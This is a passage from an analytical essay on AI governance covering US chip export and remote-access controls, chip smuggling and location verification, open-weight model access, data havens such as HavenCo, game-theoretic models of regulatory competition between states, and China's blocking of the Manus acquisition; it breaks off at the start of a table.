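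*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total and some owners keep their machines secret. In June 2025 the New York Times, citing research at Oxford University, reported that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations used. A haven that wanted to offer computing power would probably have to buy the chips from one of these two countries or invite their companies to operate there.

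### How American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

A country's export rules normally cover goods that leave its territory, but the American foreign direct product rule also covers some goods made abroad. It applies American export law to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The version for AI chips covers only those above a performance threshold. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets these conditions, because chip designers use American software and TSMC's factories use American machines.

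Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, another Taiwanese firm builds it into a server, and a distributor in Singapore sells the server to a data centre in Malaysia. The chip has never been in the United States, but the distributor may still need an American licence to ship it, and the data centre may need one to resell the server.

American officials cannot remove the chips from the Malaysian data centre, but they can refuse to let it have any more, which matters to a business that will want newer chips in a year or two. The weakness of this threat is that a data centre cut off from Nvidia can run its old chips for years, whereas a frozen bank account is useless the same day.

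The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has often changed its rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded the first controls on advanced chips, from October 2022. Later changes added two more foreign direct product rules and put 140 organisations on a list of restricted buyers, as summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for chips almost worldwide and for the parameters of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

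A new rule removed most of that framework on 19 November 2026, including the control on model parameters. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being passed on from these five countries.

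The licence requirement also covers companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they take delivery. BIS confirmed this in June 2026 guidance, described in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot legally avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters have to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, but company registries in havens often fail to collect that information.

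On paper, a company from Shanghai could find it easier to get chips such as Nvidia's H200 at home than in Kuala Lumpur. In January 2026, BIS (2026) agreed to consider sales of these chips to buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse. But it kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want the same chips in most other countries.

Companies that a restricted buyer owns can also escape the restrictions. A 2025 rule extended the restrictions to many of these affiliates, but the government soon suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

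All these rules depend on a buyer's nationality or whether it appears on a list. An AI-run company in the Marshall Islands with an owner in France, for example, would have little trouble with them, however dangerous its agent. To keep chips from companies that ignore AI safety rules, a government would have to make compliance with those rules a separate condition.

### Cloud companies as inspectors

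Most operators rent computing power, so officials could ask cloud companies to do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these companies protect models and data from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify who customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those that break the rules. Banks already do much of this to prevent money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

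Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for three months under the name of an unfamiliar company. The cloud provider would check the customer's identity and record how much computing it used. From billing data and basic technical measurements, the provider could probably tell that the customer was training a large model rather than running one. If the law required a licence for that much training, the provider would ask for it and end the service if the customer had none. Heim and colleagues think the provider could do this without reading the customer's code or data.

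More detailed checks are harder. A cloud company cannot currently confirm what data a customer trained on or whether a safety test took place unless it sees the code and data. The same limit would presumably apply to agents. From outside, a server running an agent that answers customers' questions could look much like one running an agent that defrauds them.

The proposal covers only very large users, whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. It leaves out services that offer ready-made models, though most businesses use AI this way. Heim and colleagues also warn of regulatory arbitrage, writing that success depends on many countries adopting the scheme, since otherwise AI work could move to places "with less stringent oversight". They add that the rules might make American cloud companies less attractive to foreign customers, including governments.

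An American executive order had already sought to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea has since returned in a narrower form, aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

### Renting chips abroad

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally rent time on the same chip in another country.

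In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives Abroad* described how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train a model, which the engineers then took home. The employer first signed the rental agreement through a Singapore subsidiary. When the data centre's operator wanted a less conspicuous customer, the employer set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent.

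Larger companies did the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres in South-East Asia. At a Senate hearing a year later, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These companies moved their computing to get round a restriction, so their cases are better evidence of regulatory arbitrage in AI than any warning about developers fleeing safety rules. But they went abroad for computing because they could not get chips at home, not because their own government's rules were too strict.

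The November 2026 rule narrows this route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals legally contestable.

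"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 or H200 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 of these chips:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758*

If the 300 servers in Malaysia had the usual eight chips each, and the chips were of this type, the engineers' employer was renting about three times as much.

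A company could try to stay below the limit by spreading its work over several data centres. The rule therefore adds together data centres that are networked to share work. This should make it hard to avoid the limit by splitting up the training of a large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Agents are much easier to split up, because a thousand agents doing separate jobs can run almost as well in ten unconnected data centres as in one.

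In June 2026, two lawmakers introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The act would at least protect companies that want to report, but a company that earns a lot from a customer has little reason to look closely for misuse.

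### Smuggling

Some buyers break the rules. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia, and with trying to send ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. In a case announced that December, prosecutors alleged that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Court cases show only the smugglers who got caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide largely because good data is lacking, but even the low end is far more than the 400 chips in the Malaysian case.

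Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. The acknowledgement is credible because Nvidia had good reason not to make it. Reports of the hearing do not give the number of chips involved.

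Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, promised to keep investigating, and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

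In the Megaspeed affair, Nvidia knew its direct customer but did not reliably know what happened to the chips after the sale. Port inspectors and banks face a similar problem.

### Chips that report where they are

Timing a chip's replies could help establish where it is. In the most common design, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A computer in Singapore that received such a reply could confirm that the chip was not in Shanghai, almost 4,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

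No American law yet requires exporters to secure advanced chips with a method of detecting diversion. The Chip Security Act would require it within a year of becoming law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among location signals, audits and other methods. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when only surprise ones would work, because a warned operator can move things before the inspector arrives. The objection seems right, at least if operators can predict the dates.

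The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him that the company could track its chips, but never in writing. Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators helps detect smuggling.

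On the day of the hearing, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott supported a group of chip bills. His support removed an important obstacle. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill. One would also bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

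Location checks would make chips harder to smuggle but would not stop companies from renting them remotely. If a company in Beijing, or an anonymous company in a haven, rented a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia.

### Training a model and running one

How much any of this matters for an AI agent depends on whether its operator wants to train a model or only run one. A model's parameters are numbers, and to run the model an operator has to hold them in fast memory. If a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in 4 bits, it needs

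*1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB*

(The division by 8 converts bits to bytes.) A chip with 80 GB of memory can hold about a sixth of this, so the parameters alone need seven chips. A standard server has eight, which leaves 140 GB for the text the agents are working on. Two newer chips with 288 GB each would also be enough, and hobbyists have run models of this size, slowly, on two linked Apple desktop computers.

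One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a capable model, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, had that many. A model three times as large would need 19 of the 80 GB chips, which is still a small order for a cloud company.

Training takes far more. Pilz and colleagues report that the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 chips, used 300 megawatts of power and contained hardware worth about $7 billion. Companies have since built larger ones. The table compares Colossus with a single server and with the limit in the November rule. It assumes a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the revoked executive order required developers to report, and chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum.

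| | Chips | Time for the training run | Copies of a one-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | about 990 years | 1 |
| Limit for remote access | 760 | about 10 years | 95 |
| Colossus | 200,000 | about two weeks | 25,000 |

A company that stays just below the limit would need a decade to train such a model, but could run 95 copies of one that somebody else had trained. Better training methods would shorten the decade, and developers can train useful smaller models with much less computing power. The limit still obstructs Chinese developers, as its designers intended, but it was never likely to stop anyone from running agents.

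Large fleets of agents, by contrast, need many chips, even though each copy of a model can serve several agents at once. If one server could handle 50 busy agents (an invented figure), a million agents would need 20,000 servers with 160,000 chips, almost as many as Colossus has. It would be hard to hide that many chips or buy them from smugglers unnoticed, and few cloud companies could supply them. Controls on chips could therefore limit new frontier models and very large numbers of agents. They could also slow AI-run companies that copy themselves by the thousand to escape a regulator, if each company needs much computing power of its own. If the companies are mostly paperwork and share one server, chips would be no obstacle.

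A few agents can run on a single server with eight chips. At $2.50 an hour per chip, close to what cloud companies charged in 2025, renting the eight chips costs about $175,000 a year. The server uses around 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. A smuggled shipment of 400 chips would be enough for 50 such servers, if each chip had 80 GB of memory.

### The open-weight lag

A small operator still needs a good model, and open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores, which may not reflect how well a model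 does long, messy jobs, so the practical gap could be larger.

If the gap stays at three months, a developer or government that withholds a capable closed model from an operator delays that operator by about that long. The operator can then download a similar model, and no one can take it back. The best models have spread, although they have not become smaller as Nussbaum expected.

Limits on chips can still influence which open-weight models exist in future, because training them takes chips. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so American export rules directly affect companies like its developer. The rules might lengthen the lag, but Chinese developers have kept it short through four years of controls, with some help from rented and smuggled chips. China is also building its own chip industry, which American rules have much less power over.

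### Access to closed models

An operator who wants the best model has to rent it from the developer, and developers choose their customers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic from China and other places not on its published list of supported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused to serve any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore would lose access too.

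A model developer can act much faster than a chip exporter. It can watch how a customer uses a model and close the account in minutes, cutting off access to the model. A government with authority over the developer could order it to do this, or require it to ask every customer to name a responsible person.

But a developer can enforce a ban by country or owner only if it knows who the customer is. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude so that they could train their own models on the answers. If Anthropic's figures are correct, the ban did not keep organised customers out for long, although it made access much harder for them.

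Developers in the United States also can't control what their competitors do. An operator that OpenAI refuses may find a provider that asks fewer questions, or rent an open-weight model from a company that merely hosts it. These bans mostly affect operators for whom using a model a few months ahead of the alternatives is worth the risk of identifying themselves.

### A data haven in the North Sea

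The idea of escaping these controls by putting computers beyond any government's reach predates modern AI. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs started HavenCo on a disused anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast. A former pirate radio broadcaster, Roy Bates, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo planned to host servers there for customers whose material was unwelcome elsewhere.

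HavenCo failed within a few years. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) recounts its history. The company attracted few customers, many of them gambling sites, and its founders fell out with one another and with the Bates family, who eventually took the business over. Most companies had no reason to pay extra for a server on an offshore platform. Those that wanted to escape a law usually had staff, customers or bank accounts on land, where governments could still act against them.

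Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, whereas earlier writers saw its failure as a victory for ordinary governments. HavenCo needed international law to protect Sealand from other countries, but no country recognised Sealand, and Britain had extended its territorial waters around the platform in 1987. It also needed Sealand's own law to protect it from the Bates family, but that law was whatever the family decided. When the family took control of the business, the founders had no independent court to complain to.

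An AI-run company on a lawless host's servers would be in an even weaker position than HavenCo's founders, who could at least leave the platform with their skills and savings. Whoever controls the servers could copy the company's model, read its records and, if the company keeps the keys to its digital wallet there, take the money in the wallet.

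## Why governments compete for AI companies and when that weakens limits

HavenCo had no real government behind it, but an AI company today can choose among several that want to attract it. Argentina, for example, has a bill on automated companies that openly invites them. This competition can weaken limits on AI even in a country that wants to keep them, because its government may fear that companies will leave or that another country will get ahead. How much a government loosens its limits depends largely on what it gains from lenient rules and who suffers the harm they allow.

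### Why small states undercut large ones

Economists first worked out for taxes why a small state can gain from a rate cut that would lose a large state money. Suppose a large state taxes a base of 1,000 at 20 per cent and collects 200. If it cuts the rate to 5 per cent and attracts another 300 from abroad, it collects 5 per cent of 1,300, which is 65. A small state with a base of 10 collects 2 at 20 per cent. If it makes the same cut and attracts the same 300, it collects 15.5.

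The large state loses because the lower rate also applies to everything it already taxed. To break even at 5 per cent, it would have to attract another 3,000, while the small state would have to attract only 30.

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, built a model of two countries that differ in size and compete in this way. Shoppers live on both sides of a border and cross it if the tax they save exceeds the cost of the trip. In a version with invented numbers, the large country has 1,000 shoppers, the small one has 100, and each shopper buys one item. Every euro of difference in tax sends 100 shoppers from the large country across the border. If the small country charges *t* and the large one charges *T*, they collect

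*small country: t × (100 + 100(T − t))*

*large country: T × (1,000 − 100(T − t))*

The small country does best by charging (*T* + 1) ÷ 2 and the large one by charging (*t* + 10) ÷ 2. Both conditions hold only when the small country charges €4 and the large one €7. The table compares that outcome with two kinds of agreement.

| | Small country's tax | Large country's tax | Shoppers who cross | Small country collects | Large country collects |
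|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | €4.00 | €7.00 | 300 | €1,600 | €4,900 |
| Same tax in both | €5.50 | €5.50 | 0 | €550 | €5,500 |
| Minimum tax of €5.50 | €5.50 | €7.75 | 225 | €1,788 | €6,006 |

A common tax rate drives away the small country's foreign shoppers, because they no longer save money by crossing the border. A minimum rate still lets the small country charge less than its neighbour, and the neighbour can raise its own tax without losing as many shoppers, so both countries collect more. Kanbur and Keen proved that both results hold for any common or minimum rate between the two rates the countries would choose on their own.

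The result depends on the model's assumptions. Yasar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, also lets pre-tax prices differ between the countries and finds that a common tax rate can then benefit the small one. The 1993 model covers only taxes on goods, but later work by Keen and Kai Konrad found a similar structure in profit shifting, according to *Optimal Corporate Income Tax Policy for Large Developing Countries*, a working paper from the Indonesian tax firm DDTC.

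A small state gives up even less by relaxing its AI rules than by cutting its taxes. It has few AI companies that would pay less or behave worse as a result, and few residents whom an unsafe agent could harm. In return, it can collect registration fees from companies that do all their business elsewhere.

### Why large states relax their rules too

By the same reasoning, a large state should seldom lower its standards, since it has many residents to protect. It may do so anyway if it wants a national champion, a domestic company that the government favours so that the country has a leading firm in that industry. A leading AI company brings in wages and taxes. It may also supply the armed forces and give its government power over countries that depend on its products, as American officials have found with chips.

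*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements of this reasoning from governments and companies. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In April, the European Commission, which proposes EU law, said it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI.

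Governments that want a national champion do not always loosen their rules. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China used tough enforcement against its internet platforms to push them towards core technologies such as AI.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows when two states would relax a limit that both would rather keep. If only one of them relaxes it, business worth *g* moves there from the other. Each state that relaxes also causes harm worth *h*. A share *d* of that harm falls at home and the rest falls on the other state. Relaxing pays when

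*g > d × h*

The condition for relaxing limits is the same whether or not the other state has already relaxed its own. A state that relaxes first gains business, and one that follows wins back business it would otherwise lose. The problem arises because the condition leaves out the harm to the other state.

The table uses invented figures (*g* = 4 and *h* = 10) and scores each result against the case where both states keep the limit.

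| | 20% of the harm falls at home | All of the harm falls at home |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Only A relaxes | A: +2, B: −12 | A: −6, B: −4 |
| Both relax | A: −10, B: −10 | A: −10, B: −10 |

When only 20 per cent of the harm falls at home, each state does better by relaxing its limit whatever the other does, and both end up 10 worse off than if both had kept it. When all of the harm falls at home, a state that relaxes alone gains 4 in business but suffers 10 in harm, so both keep the limit without a treaty. With these figures, a state does better by relaxing only if less than 40 per cent of the harm falls at home.

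The share of the harm that falls within a country therefore matters as much as the total. If a hiring agent treats local applicants unfairly, most of the harm stays in the country that allowed it. If an agent runs scams in foreign languages, nearly all of the harm falls abroad. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could hurt people everywhere, so a country with 4 per cent of the world's population might bear only about 4 per cent of the harm. If the harm was large enough, even that share could outweigh the gain from relaxing limits, provided the government believed the risk was real.

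Military rivalry makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Suppose all the harm falls at home, but a state that keeps the limit while its rival relaxes loses 12 instead of 4, because it falls behind in weapons as well as in business. If A expects B to keep the limit, A still does better by keeping it too. If A expects B to relax, A loses 12 by keeping the limit and 10 by relaxing it, so it relaxes. Both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but each might relax its limit because it fears the other is about to.

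A third country can also change this calculation by threatening tariffs against any state that keeps the limit. If the tariffs are worth *x*, keeping the limit is worthwhile only when *d × h > g + x*. In the right-hand column of the table, a threat worth more than 6 would make dropping the limit the better choice.

### Signs that competition is eroding limits

The EU has postponed an important part of its AI Act while under pressure to compete for AI companies. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as an agent that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027.

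American officials had campaigned against rules like these for most of 2025. Abiri writes that the Trump administration threatened to leave international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate as it had. That August, Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Commission proposed the delay in November.

The timing fits the idea that American pressure worked, but the EU had other reasons. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and in July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The public record doesn't show how much the American threats added to this pressure from within Europe.

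The EU's concessions are also easy to exaggerate. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU added its ban on apps that make fake nude images in the same period. It delayed other duties by 16 months but did not repeal them, though it could delay them again.

Companies have warned that they might leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, partly by arguing that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that moving would not exempt companies, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California.

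In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of how people used them. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A company's warning that it will relocate is weak evidence that it would, because a company that intends to stay has just as much reason to give one. But the warning can still change the law. If a legislature drops a rule in response, companies stay and relocation data won't show that the warning worked. Competition may therefore be weakening limits even if no companies leave.

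### Reasons to doubt the race

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the belief that governments gain by relaxing rules. Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it is wrong even for a government that cares only about its own security.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a government that gives up safety rules for speed gains a few months' advantage at most. In the game, this makes *g* smaller. Abiri also argues that good regulation costs little and can even speed up innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Finally, weaker rules expose the country itself to dangers, including disinformation and easier access to biological weapons, which makes *d × h* larger.

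The argument about short leads is well supported, since open-weight models now follow the best closed ones by about three months. But short leads also weaken the case for one country acting alone to restrain AI, because if dangerous abilities spread within months, a country with strict rules will soon face agents built under another country's rules. A few months may also matter more than Abiri allows if AI speeds up AI research, because the leading country could use the time to extend its lead.

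Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is less convincing. The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's, yet it attracts far more private investment in AI. Deep capital markets, a single language and many other factors explain that difference, so it doesn't show that regulation drives investment away.

Research on pollution is more useful here, because economists have spent decades looking for "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industries through weak environmental law. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The losses it did find, in trade, jobs and the location of plants, were mostly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. These findings support the view that regulation costs less than companies say.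 The review also found that strict rules encourage companies to invent cleaner technology, though the benefits usually don't cover what the rules cost them.

An AI company may have little more than staff and rented chips, so it is much easier to move than a steelworks, and regulation could have a larger effect on where it locates. But the EU's AI Act applies to AI products sold in the EU even if the company is based elsewhere, whereas a steelworks that moves abroad can often ship its product home under ordinary trade rules. AI companies that want European customers would therefore gain much less by moving than a polluter would.

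American states provide a more direct test, because a company can move between them without leaving the country or its investors. California's SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law will start in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's law starts at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

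New York and Illinois copied California's approach and made parts of it stricter, whereas a race to attract developers should have led them to offer weaker rules. There is also no well-documented case of a leading developer leaving any of the three states because of these laws.

This is still a weak test, because two of the laws have not taken effect and all three mostly require things that leading developers were already doing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A company is unlikely to leave the state to avoid publishing a document it has already written. Moving might not help either, since New York's law also covers models that people use in the state.

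Congress has shown more interest in a race than the states have. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of a much larger budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. That argument had almost no effect in the Senate, which removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

### What rivalry is good for

Competition between governments can also improve rules. Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best, and a single worldwide rule could spread a mistake everywhere. From 2028, researchers will be able to compare developers' conduct before and after Illinois's audits began. Other states can copy the audits if auditors find serious problems at a reasonable cost, and Illinois can drop them if they produce only paperwork.

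Rivalry also lets people escape bad rules. A government might require every agent to report its users' political opinions, or protect a state-owned company by refusing licences to its competitors. Companies that could move could serve the public from another country, and the threat of their leaving might make the government reconsider. The two-state game leaves out cases where a rule prevents almost no harm and relaxing it is good policy, because it assumes that the limit prevents more harm than it causes.

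Even in the tax model, coordination is not always best. The summary of *Jeux Sans Frontieres* says the ideal response to freer cross-border trade may be to do "absolutely nothing".

The benefits of such experiments are greatest when the people who bear the risk live in the state that runs them. Illinois voters can punish a government whose audits fail. But if a haven tries out unsupervised agents and they defraud people in France, the victims can't vote in the haven, and its government may never count them. It would learn that the fees were good but little about the harm.

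### How China stopped Manus from leaving

The case of Manus, an AI agent developer that moved from China to Singapore, shows that a government may refuse to let a promising company leave. Discussions of regulatory competition usually assume that companies are free to do so.

Manus began in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025, when it released its agent. It did not build its own model; the agent ran on existing Western models, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators still celebrated the company as a successor to DeepSeek, whose cheap, capable model had impressed people around the world that January.

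When Manus moved in July 2025, it closed its Chinese offices, transferred its core staff and re-registered its parent company. Crellin writes that the move avoided both American limits on investment and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. When Meta bought the company that December, it promised that Manus would stop operating in China.

China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026. In March the authorities barred Manus's two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, in a single sentence that gave no reasons.

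O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note, explains how Chinese officials could undo the sale of a Singaporean company. They had considered rules on technology exports and data transfers, but those did not let them reverse a change of ownership. They relied instead on a 2021 system for reviewing foreign investment on national security grounds, which covers indirect investments and gives officials wide discretion. They had never before used it to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, which suggests that officials cared about where the technology and its makers came from, regardless of where the company was registered.

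A court in Singapore or California might not have enforced the order, but China did not need one because it had power over the founders and Meta had its own reasons to avoid a long dispute. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back from Meta by August. The planned price was about $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

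AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the company raised more than US$500 million (S$639 million) in October from investors including Tencent and Boyu Capital. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of about $500 million by June, five times the rate when Meta bought it. Manus has considered setting up a joint venture in China and listing its shares in Hong Kong, though it will not start on a listing before 2027. But if Chinese companies own more than half of Manus, Anthropic's ownership rule would bar it from using Claude.

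Beijing has also made it harder for others to follow. On 1 June it announced new rules on outbound investment, which *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) links to deals like the one for Manus. The rules took effect a month later and give officials broad powers over cross-border flows of capital and staff (CNA, *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments*, 2026). Since 15 September, officials have also been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure would put technological security at risk (IANS, *China's new 'digital iron curtain'*, 2026).

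On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The magazine writer Rong (荣) (2026) describes the list in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). Companies would need permission to sell a listed technology to a foreign owner, and for any change of control involving foreigners. The restricted models include any that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. The list also restricts agent technology that meets certain tests, such as picking correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90 per cent of the time.

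The draft does not stop foreigners from using Chinese AI over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. Rong therefore expects open-weight models such as Kimi K3 to escape the restrictions in practice. A Chinese developer could give such a model away worldwide but still need permission to sell the company that made it. The rules are plainly meant to keep skilled people and future profits in China and would do little to stop dangerous models from spreading.

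An analyst told the Associated Press that the Manus order mirrors American export controls and investment curbs. The comparison is partly fair, since each government is trying to keep something valuable from the other, but American export controls mostly hold back chips, whereas China held back two people in this case.

Manus is only one company, and few democracies would stop a founder from travelling because of a business deal. But the case matters for the theory of competition because a government that can keep its companies at home has less need to offer them lenient rules. China greatly raised *M*, the cost of leaving, in the earlier test for when moving is worthwhile. An AI-run company with no founders or relatives in China would be much harder to hold, so this power works best on companies least like the ones LoPucki feared.

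### Small havens and major powers

Small havens and major powers can both weaken a limit on AI, but other countries have very different ways of responding to each.

| | Small haven | Major power |
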